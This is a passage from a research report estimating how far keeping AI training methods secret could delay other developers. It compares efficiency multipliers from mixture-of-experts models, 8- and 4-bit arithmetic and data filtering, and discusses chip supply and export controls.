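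Much of the spread comes from differences in design, since "mixture of experts" covers models that use one expert in 8 as well as models that use one in 64, and the sparser ones save more. The size of the experts probably explains most of the difference between the two 2025 studies. For 32 full-sized experts like those of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the Ling team's formula gives a multiplier of about 3 at 10^22 FLOP, close to the 3.5 from the other study. This is only a rough check, since the Ling team did not test experts that large, and the match is worse at 10^20 FLOP (1.9 against 2.9).

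The measured advantage of sparse models also depends on training choices. Clark and colleagues (2022) held the amount of training data fixed and concluded that the advantage disappears above a certain model size. Tian and colleagues argue that fixing the data put sparse models at a disadvantage, because they need more tokens than dense models to perform at their best. A 2024 study found multipliers above 10, which Tian and colleagues attribute partly to a sparser starting design and partly to using the same training settings at every scale.

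The choice of dense baseline can change the estimated compute saving just as much. The Ling team's 6.1-billion-parameter dense model trained on about 164 tokens per parameter, far more than it takes to reach its loss with the least compute. Developers commonly train small models this way because they cost less to run. But on Ludziejewski and colleagues' curve, a larger dense model trained on less data would reach the same loss with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 4 times the sparse model's compute instead of 7. The sparse model could also have needed less compute with fewer tokens, so 4 is not a corrected estimate of the saving.

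The gain grows with compute in both studies. The table gives multipliers calculated from the published formulas. The Ling paper does not give the bases of its logarithms, so the last row uses the bases that reproduce the paper's predictions.

| Sparse design | At 10^20 FLOP | At 10^22 FLOP | At 10^24 FLOP | Source of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 full-sized experts, 1 active | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | Ludziejewski and colleagues |
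| 32 full-sized experts, 1 active | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | Ludziejewski and colleagues |
| Many small experts, about 3 per cent active | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 | Tian and colleagues |

The last column of multipliers deserves little confidence because it lies more than a thousand times beyond most of the experiments. Whether the multipliers keep growing depends on whether extra experts change the exponent of the scaling law or only its constant, in which case the multiplier would be the same at every scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines this question. Either way, a small developer gains substantially, since the multipliers are already between 1.7 and 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the small group's budget.

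### What the method demands in return

Sparse models save operations but need more memory, because the chips must store every expert, including those that are idle for a given token. At 2 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes before it processes any text. Training takes much more, with a common rule of thumb being 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the correction calculated for it and the optimiser's running averages.

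Sparse models can still outperform dense ones that take up the same amount of memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained sparse and dense models with the same compute and 1.1 billion total parameters each. The sparse models had fewer active parameters, were trained on more tokens and reached a lower loss. They also needed 36 to 61 per cent fewer operations per token to run. But the best number of experts falls when memory is tight. If a model has to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, the best number is 8 for a training budget of 10^23 FLOP, while a dense model is best at 10^24 FLOP.

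The next requirement is fast links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, eight to a machine. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back at every layer. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once, and limited each token to experts in at most four machines, because links between machines were about a third as fast as links inside them.

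The effort helped the main run reach about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, calculated from its 2.664 million chip-hours. That is 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Most of the multiplications used faster 8-bit numbers, however, so a run with less communication might have been considerably faster. Ludziejewski et al. and Tian et al. count theoretical operations rather than time, so an actor short of chips would probably save less than their multipliers suggest.

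Routing also has to stay stable for weeks. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved state during its run. Teams that reuse a dense model's settings may do worse. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the number of experts rises, and that ignoring this harms models with 32 experts.

These demands affect the three illustrative actors differently.

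The small group's eight H100s can all sit in one machine, so the group is limited by memory rather than by links between machines. The eight chips hold 640 gigabytes. The best 32-expert model for the group's budget of 10^22 FLOP has about 265 billion parameters in total and would need over 4 terabytes to train. The Ling team's test model would need only about 280 gigabytes. Training it took between 5 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^21 FLOP, depending on how the attention work is counted, which is within the group's budget. The matching dense model would take about four times that budget. The group can therefore gain from sparse training, but it has to choose a small model and train it on a great deal of text.

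The smaller firm or state has about 1,000 chips, which give it enough memory for much larger models. It needs those chips in one place with fast connections, which limits the hardware it can rent. If it wants its model to run on one eight-chip machine, 16 experts is the best number at 10^24 FLOP, according to Ludziejewski and colleagues.

The national laboratory has everything it needs for sparse training. It could do three runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, on five times as many chips. Export controls that slow the links between chips would hurt sparse training more than dense training, but a skilled team can recover much of the loss with software, as DeepSeek did.

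### What a developer could still withhold

Very little of the basic method is secret. Researchers described networks of experts with a router in 1991 and applied them to large language models in 2017. DeepSeek has published its balancing rule, its limit on how far tokens travel and its scheme for overlapping communication with computation. Tian and colleagues give formulas for the learning rate and batch size, recommend one shared expert, and report the best range of expert sizes. Their employer, a commercial developer, could have kept all of this secret. Releasing a model's parameters also discloses the number and size of its experts.

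Developers could still keep their large-scale tuning secret. None of these studies measured the best activation ratio for a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and a leading developer that has measured it need not publish the result. It could also withhold how quickly to adjust the balancing biases, or how to keep routing stable with far more experts than others use. Interactions between design choices are also a gap in the published work, because the Ling team varied the choices one at a time and assumed that their effects were largely independent.

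Some of these secrets may be worth little. The Ling team found that performance barely changed when attention's share of the operations varied from 20 to 50 per cent. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats this share as something to adjust with compute and sparsity, and argues that setting it wrong raises the loss. Both results are public, so a developer that hides its own setting protects at most the difference between its choice and a published recommendation.

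The gap between the two sets of 2025 results gives a rough idea of how much efficiency better tuning could add. Moving from 32 full-sized experts to many small ones doubles the multiplier at 10^22 FLOP, from about 3.5 to about 7. By the delay formula in the previous section, keeping that improvement secret indefinitely would have delayed an actor without it by at most about 6 months. Keeping the whole method secret, at a multiplier of 7, could have caused a delay of up to 16 months, but researchers have already published it.

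## Experiments on low-precision arithmetic

Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster by representing numbers with fewer bits, while sparse training reduces the number of operations. DeepSeek-V3's training used both, with most multiplications done on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia has since trained large models mostly in 4 bits.

### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, and some hold the exponent, which sets the number's rough size. The rest, called the mantissa, hold its digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. DeepSeek's 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. The usual 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

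Circuits that multiply numbers with fewer bits are smaller, so a chip can hold more of them, and the numbers take less time to fetch from memory. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that matrix multiplication on the company's Blackwell chips is twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in BF16, and four to six times as fast in 4-bit formats. The inputs to each multiplication also take up less memory, but training still needs a precise copy of the model. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with 4-bit multiplication while keeping the parameters in 16 bits, and a master copy of them and the optimiser's running averages in 32 bits.

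### What goes wrong, and the remedies

A value too large for the format overflows, and one too small is rounded to zero. Suppose a layer contains the values 60, 12, 2 and 0.4. Dividing them all by 10 makes the largest fit the 4-bit format, but the others become 1.2, 0.2 and 0.04, which round to 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying by 10 again gives 60, 10, 0 and 0, so the two smallest values are lost because the scale was set to fit the largest.

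Rounding errors matter most for gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each parameter, because many of them are tiny. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia compared two copies of a smaller model after a trillion tokens and found about three times as many zero gradients in the 4-bit copy as in the 16-bit one. If such errors build up, training can diverge, meaning the loss starts to rise and does not recover.

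The main remedy is to give each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. If 2 and 0.4 were in a separate block, dividing by a third would turn them into 6 and 1.2, which would round to 6 and 1 and convert back to 2 and 0.33. DeepSeek used one factor for every 128 activations (the values that pass between layers) and one for each 128-by-128 block of parameters. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16, with an 8-bit factor for each block and a 32-bit factor for the whole array. MXFP4, an open standard, has coarser scaling because it uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors.

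Another method is to add up results in higher precision. Each output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products. DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of this running sum when it multiplies 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in sums of 4,096 products. Its software therefore moves the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related problem that Nvidia had with a model of 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. To speed up communication, the team began adding up the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. Training diverged after about 8 trillion tokens, and the team had to go back to an earlier saved state and return to 32-bit sums.

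Some parts of a model work poorly at low precision. DeepSeek kept the router, the attention calculation and the first and last steps of the model in 16 or 32 bits. Nvidia found that training diverged if every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplying) used 4 bits. It recommends keeping about 15 per cent of these layers in higher precision, mostly near the end of the model.

Rounding can also introduce a bias. If 2.3 always rounds to 2, the error always has the same sign and accumulates over many steps. Stochastic rounding turns 2.3 into 3 30 per cent of the time and into 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.3. Nvidia uses it only for gradients, because the noise it adds makes the forward calculation worse. Nvidia also applies a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the values in a group so that an outlier is spread across its neighbours.

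A training recipe for one format may not work for another. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared Huawei's 4-bit format, HiF4, with MXFP4 and NVFP4. Stochastic rounding slightly helped MXFP4 and NVFP4 but made HiF4 worse, and NVFP4 diverged in every run that omitted its array-wide scaling factor.

### How much worse the models are

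To measure how much low precision affects training, researchers train the same model on the same data in two formats and compare the losses. DeepSeek did this with two models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). The losses differed by less than 0.25 per cent, which DeepSeek considers within the random variation between runs. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier 8-bit methods were not stable enough to save money, and that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own software if they had been.

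The 4-bit gaps are larger. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six 4-bit variants, the best of which keeps the model's last four blocks in 16 bits.

| Source | Model | Tokens | Comparison | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, sparse | About 1 trillion | 8-bit against BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 against 8-bit | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end |
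| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4-bit against BF16 | NVFP4 1.5%, MXFP4 2.5% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | Six 4-bit variants against BF16 | 0.87% to 2.88% |
| Taghian and colleagues | 1 billion, 8 billion and 30 billion (sparse) | 50 billion | 4-bit against BF16 | HiF4 0.85% to 1.25%, NVFP4 0.99% to 1.26%, MXFP4 1.44% to 1.75% |
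| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, sparse | 20 trillion | NVFP4 against short BF16 runs | Under 0.4% on average |

These gaps barely show up in most test scores. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 per cent for the 8-bit version. It did worse on programming, 56.7 against 59.5, though Nvidia thinks that difference may be noise.

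Even so, closing the gap in loss would take a fair amount of compute. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4 in the 8-billion-parameter comparison, where the two were about one percentage point apart. At that rate, NVFP4 would need roughly 60 per cent more tokens to match BF16, while DeepSeek's 8-bit format would need at most 8 per cent more. These figures are rough because extra tokens help less as a run gets longer. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training removes much of the gap. Still, the figures suggest that low precision has an efficiency multiplier below 1 when compute is measured in operations, at about 0.6 for NVFP4 and at least 0.9 for DeepSeek's 8-bit format.

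The penalty seems to shrink as models grow. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia reports a penalty of less than 1 per cent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and less than 0.6 per cent for one with 8 billion. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) fits a trend to sparse models of 10 million to 324 million parameters and finds that the penalty shrinks as compute increases but doesn't disappear. If this holds generally, 4-bit training is more useful to developers with large budgets than to those with small ones.

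The result for the 550-billion-parameter model is less direct than the others, because Nvidia never trained a full 16-bit version. It copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The model diverged a second time at around 16 trillion tokens. Nvidia could not explain this, but switching to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit arithmetic may not have been the cause.

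### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat low precision as a loss of parameters. For parameters stored in P bits, their law has the form

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the actual number of parameters and γ measures how sensitive the model is to precision. With an illustrative γ of 2, a model keeps 98 per cent of its effective parameters at 8 bits and 86 per cent at 4. If the 4-bit version also runs much faster, a developer may do best to train a larger model in lower precision. *QuEST* (2025) puts the best trade-off at around 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3.

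The exact law is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits poorly for formats with few bits. It also predicts that more data eventually makes a model trained at low precision worse, though this happens later with larger models and smaller blocks. There is no sign so far of a growing penalty in Nvidia's largest model. When its copies first switched to BF16, the gap was 0.27 per cent at 5 trillion tokens, 0.28 at 10 trillion and 0.25 at 16 trillion.

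Small experiments are a poor guide to which 4-bit training recipe is best. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which follows several recipes over a trillion tokens, finds that their ranking changes early in training and settles only later. Short tests can catch a recipe that fails badly, but not one that slowly loses accuracy. If a developer kept a good recipe secret, it would therefore be expensive for an outsider to rediscover. However, Nvidia publishes its recipe and includes it in free software.

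### Operations and chip-hours

DeepSeek-V3's main run averaged about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high at about 1,980 trillion. DeepSeek says 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of multiplication in theory. It is unclear how much it sped up the whole run, because nobody has trained V3 in 16 bits for comparison.

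*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that V3 had a compute-equivalent gain of about 11 over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate compares chip-hours, 30.84 million for Llama and 2.788 million for V3 including its later training, and the paper acknowledges that the chips differed. The ratio of operations is also about 11. Llama is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The two ratios agree only because Meta's H100s, working in 16 bits, averaged about 330 trillion operations per second each, almost the same as DeepSeek's H800s. If the H800s had run twice as fast, the ratio of chip-hours would have been about 22, but V3 would still have used the same number of operations.

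Measured speed-ups can be far below theoretical speed-ups. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that 4-bit training was only about 20 per cent faster overall than BF16, because much of the work in training is not matrix multiplication. If that model had the same loss gap as Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model, training on the extra tokens needed to close it would take more time than 4-bit training saved. Models that spend a larger share of their training time on matrix multiplication should gain more.

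Legal compute thresholds are set in number of operations, regardless of precision. By the formula, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU threshold, and it would have taken as many operations in 16 bits. A developer might use more operations in low precision if it trained for longer to make up the lost accuracy.

Low precision does, however, weaken chip controls, because it allows more training on a limited stock of chips. The national laboratory can perform 10^25 FLOP in a month on 10,000 chips. If low precision made its runs 20 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy, it could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. By the delay formula, keeping the recipe secret could then delay the laboratory by at most about six weeks. If low precision doubled its speed, the maximum delay would be about six months.

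US export limits also allow more operations per second as developers move to numbers with fewer bits, because TPP, the rules' measure of chip performance, multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 therefore gets the same score in 8 bits as in 16. A chip just under the limit of 21,000 TPP for case-by-case review can perform at most about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but 5,250 trillion 4-bit ones if it supports them.

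### Which chips support the formats

A developer gets the full speed-up from a low-precision format only on chips with circuits for that format. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and the H200, has circuits for 8-bit arithmetic but not for 4-bit. Blackwell chips have 4-bit circuits but are barred from sale to China. Chinese developers can read Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, but they have few legal ways to use it at full speed.

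Software gets around part of this problem. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes a system that stores and sends activations in 4 bits, then converts them to 8 bits for multiplication, so the multiplications still run at 8-bit speed. In tests on a 671-billion-parameter model, the system used less memory and was faster than ordinary 8-bit training, with similar convergence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method for post-training, the stage after the main training run. The method rounds the expert parameters to 4 bits and converts them back to 8 for computation, so DeepSeek can keep its existing 8-bit training software.

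Huawei's newer chips support 4-bit arithmetic directly. The Ascend 950PR appeared in March 2026 in a card that performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but it is meant for running models, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. The training version, the 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second in 8 bits and 2,000 trillion in MXFP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Its 4-bit speed is about the same as an H200's 8-bit speed. MXFP4 lost more accuracy than NVFP4 in Nvidia's and Huawei's comparisons, although in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* it did better than three of the five NVFP4 variants. The 950DT does not support NVFP4 or Huawei's own HiF4, which arrives with the Ascend 960. Taghian and colleagues had to simulate all three 4-bit formats on older Ascend chips,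 which let them measure accuracy but not speed.

Supply is the bigger problem. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT only in 2027 and admits that it cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. It plans to release the 960DT, which is twice as fast, in the first quarter of 2027. Huawei's cloud division set 30 September 2026 as the date to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs to run its models, not to train them, and leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training.

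Export controls have held Chinese developers back in 4-bit training for more than a year after Nvidia published its recipe, except where they could rent or smuggle Blackwell chips. The controls have not held them back in 8-bit training, which DeepSeek had working on H800s by 2024. They also do little against a small group outside the restricted countries, which can rent eight Blackwell chips and use Nvidia's recipe as published.

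## Experiments on data quality

Better training data lets a model reach the same result with fewer tokens, without changing how the model calculates. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Better data might also explain most progress in AI software, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of this progress can change them by almost a factor of 10. Developers who publish a model's parameters often keep its data recipe secret, so data methods are an important test of whether secrecy delays other actors.

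### How developers improve training text

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The raw pages are full of menus, adverts and gibberish, and many are copies of other pages.

Removing duplicates is hard because most copies are not exact. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did it. Their software broke each page into overlapping runs of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. If two pages matched on every fingerprint in any one group, the software treated them as duplicates and kept one. Doing this across all 96 snapshots of the archive left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models trained on them. In one snapshot from 2013, the software kept a tenth of the text, which was worse than the nine-tenths it removed.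 Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

Filtering with a classifier means training a small program to recognise good text, scoring every page with it and keeping the best. For FineWeb-Edu, the Hugging Face team had Meta's Llama 3 70B model grade sample pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to imitate the grades. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that keeping pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 2 left 5.4 trillion.

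Developers also choose how much text to take from each source. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, replaced a third of the web text in a model's training data with Wikipedia, books, code and other sources that developers usually consider good. This raised the model's average score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from an older dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text came from their own best-filtered dataset.

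Rewriting uses a language model to turn a web page into more useful training text, such as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers.

The order of the data can matter too, and some developers save their best text for the end of training. Li and colleagues finished their largest run on a mix of 70 per cent strictly filtered web text and 30 per cent mathematics. They ran this final stage twice from the same point in training, once for 200 billion tokens and once for 270 billion, and averaged the two models' parameters.

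### From test scores to multipliers

To isolate the effect of data, researchers train the same model with the same settings on the same number of tokens, and change only the text. They compare scores on tests rather than losses, because some text is easier to predict than other text.

To convert a score into an efficiency multiplier, researchers take the compute budget at which the baseline data gives that score and divide it by the smallest budget at which the new data gives the same score. If a model scores 50 after training on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and an identical model scores 50 after 40 billion tokens of better text, the multiplier is 2.5.

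### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues built a shared test bed for data methods, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, 53 tests and fixed training settings at five scales, from 2 × 10^19 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. They ran 416 baseline experiments. The best filter was a very simple classifier based on single words and pairs of words. Its examples of good text were written responses to instructions and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pages gave a main score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia was the example of good text.

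A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, beat Meta's Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, with a seventh of the compute. A longer run used 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B and scored 64 per cent on MMLU, against 66 for Llama 3 8B. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of data, because Meta also used its own training settings. In a better-controlled comparison from the same paper, training on 138 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline gave higher scores than training on 276 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, so the multiplier between these two public datasets was more than 2.

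Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models with 1.71 billion parameters each. They trained two on every version of the data to reduce the effect of a lucky sample. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU scores of models trained on Matrix, another public dataset, with almost 10 times fewer tokens.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by employees of DatologyAI, which sells data curation. A model with 8 billion parameters reached a given average score on 14 tests after training on 23.2 billion tokens of the paper's rewritten dataset. It needed 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, to reach the same score, which gives a multiplier of 7.7. Against Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's public set of rewritten text, the multiplier was 2.7. Neither figure counts the compute spent on rewriting. If a model with 8 billion parameters wrote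 40 per cent of the text, from pages about as long as its rewrites, counting that compute would lower the 7.7 to about 6.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared data with model design directly. They picked a public dataset and a public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using the combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, and the same change in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. They measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains. The newer data may therefore give only about a 4-fold gain to a developer who already has the 2025 model recipe.

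| Better data | Baseline | Baseline's compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 6.6 | Li and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline | Llama 2 7B | 8 × 10^22 | More than 7 | Li and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 1.1 × 10^22 | More than 2 | Li and colleagues |
| BeyondWeb | RedPajama | 9 × 10^21 | 7.7 | Maini and colleagues |
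| BeyondWeb | Nemotron-Synth | 9 × 10^21 | 2.7 | Maini and colleagues |
| 2025 public dataset | 2019 public dataset | 10^19 | 12.0 | Patel and Han |

### Why the multipliers differ

The largest figures mostly come from weak baselines. BeyondWeb's multiplier falls by nearly two-thirds when the baseline is Nemotron-Synth, another set of rewritten text. Even that baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because Maini and colleagues used a mix that was 60 per cent RedPajama, and an outsider could replace the RedPajama with a well-filtered dataset.

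Llama 3 8B is a weak baseline for a different reason. Meta trained a small model on a very large amount of text, 15 trillion tokens, as the Ling team did with its dense model. A standard scaling law, which Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, predicts the loss both models would have reached if they had learned from the same data. Models with a better balance of size and data could reach those two losses with amounts of training compute that differ by a factor of only 4. On this estimate, better data and training made up for a factor of about 4, not 6.6.

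Some tests also resemble the text that the filter was built to find. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, and MMLU consists of exam questions. Patel and Han found that the Pile, a varied dataset with patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 dataset on their tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English. The Pile might have done better than the 2019 dataset on a programming test. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for DCLM-Baseline's results, because the scores rose slightly when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and another test. Style alone doesn't explain much either. Maini and colleagues raised the share of conversational text from under 4 per cent to 50 per cent and gained only 0.9 points.

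A small error in scores can change the multiplier a lot. BeyondWeb led Nemotron-Synth by 2.6 points, and if one of those points were noise, the multiplier would fall from 2.7 to about 1.8.

The difference in size matters most for secrecy. Patel and Han's runs used a thousandth of the small group's compute, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering can also leave too little text for a large run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, the small group's 10^22 FLOP calls for about 180 billion tokens, which FineWeb-Edu can easily supply. The national laboratory's 10^25 FLOP calls for 5.8 trillion, so it would have to go through FineWeb-Edu more than four times or accept a looser filter. Repeated text is less useful than new text. In one of Maini and colleagues'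 tests, a model that saw 10 billion tokens twice scored 45.5, while one that saw 20 billion different tokens scored 46.2.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from data selection at up to a factor of 3, but they judged the figure highly uncertain and left it out of their accounting of progress. They note that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Their caution seems right because the measured multipliers depend so much on the baseline, though 3 may be too low for the newest datasets.

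### Rewriting text and copying a stronger model

A language model can produce training text by rewriting an existing page, which supplies the facts, or by writing without a source, using what it learned in its own training. A new model trained on the second kind of text partly copies what the older model learned. This is close to distillation, and it depends more on access to a good model than on a secret method.

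Maini and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, using models with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, half of them synthetic. Models trained on textbook-style material, which a larger model wrote mostly from its own knowledge, scored 47.1. Those trained on a smaller model's plain summaries of web pages scored 46.7, and those trained on repeats of the original pages scored 45.5. Training on BeyondWeb gave a score of 50.4, so its gains seem to come from more than copying.

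The rewriting model did not have to be strong. Of four models from different families, the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training data. Size helped up to a point, with scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 for rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Still, every rewriter had learned from far more text than the pages it rewrote, and may have passed on some of that knowledge. This transfer could matter more for difficult skills than for the fairly basic ones tested here.

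Anyone can download a model with 3 billion parameters, so an actor with little compute can already rewrite text. But a developer can keep secret how to do it well. Rewriting pages only as questions and answers raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 56.6 to 58.4, while BeyondWeb's mixture of styles raised it to 63.7. Maini and colleagues publish their simple instruction for summaries, but not the instructions used for BeyondWeb.

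### Why data recipes may stay secret longer than architectures

A developer who releases a model's parameters reveals its architecture but can keep the training data secret. It is very hard to work out from the model how the developer chose that data, because the parameters contain no list of documents and many different filters and mixtures could lead to similar scores.

Developers often keep their data methods secret. Li and colleagues observe that developers are sharing fewer details of their training data, even for models with public parameters, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Penedo and colleagues call data curation strategies "closely guarded trade secrets". Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, agree that open-weight developers hide their data mixtures, but doubt that this matters much.

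A leaked data recipe would help even the small group, because filtering takes little compute. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over 15 trillion tokens took about 6,000 hours on H100 chips. To get 200 billion good tokens, the group would need to score about 2.3 trillion, which would take its eight chips five days. The simpler classifier in DataComp-LM should take much less compute. Searching for a good recipe is more expensive but still affordable. Penedo and colleagues' experiments took 80,000 chip-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour.

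The main argument against relying on these secrets is that good alternatives are already public. Li and colleagues released their raw pool, software, models and finished dataset, and Penedo and colleagues released theirs. Other teams build on this work, as *GneissWeb* did with FineWeb. An excluded actor can download the filtered text without understanding the filter.

A secret data recipe therefore helps only to the extent that it beats the best public dataset. The closest available measurement is for DatologyAI's BeyondWeb, which made training 2.7 times as fast as the public dataset Nemotron-Synth did. By the delay formula, keeping a recipe with that advantage secret indefinitely could delay an actor by at most about 8 months. Leading developers may have better recipes than DatologyAI's, but they have not published comparisons that would show it.

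Private text may be harder to replace than a private recipe. Nearly all the datasets in these experiments are selected from the same public web pages, which don't include text that a developer licenses or pays experts to write. Without that text, an outsider who learned the whole recipe could still be unable to follow it. Patel and Han did not measure the value of such text. It could matter most for specialised dangerous capabilities, which the general tests barely cover. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and mathematics, so DCLM-Baseline's multiplier is a poor guide to the compute needed for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

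## Experiments on whether gains hold at small scale and can be rediscovered cheaply

Experiments show which methods work with the amount of compute a small actor has. The compute used in past research gives an idea of how much outsiders would need to rediscover those methods.

### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier statistical estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the attention-based design behind almost all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

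Most components made little difference. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, gave a gain of 1.44 times. A newer function inside the feed-forward network gave 1.17 times, and the schedule for changing the learning rate gave less than 1.05 times. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from rescaling each layer's values before attention instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), gave a gain of 1.67 times.

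The combined gains were also smaller than the separate results predicted. Multiplying those results predicts that the changes made to Transformers since 2017 are worth a factor of 3.55 together, but the team measured 1.33. For the full change from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7, but the team measured 7.9. They suggest that an older part may work worse in a modern model than in the model it came from. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes.

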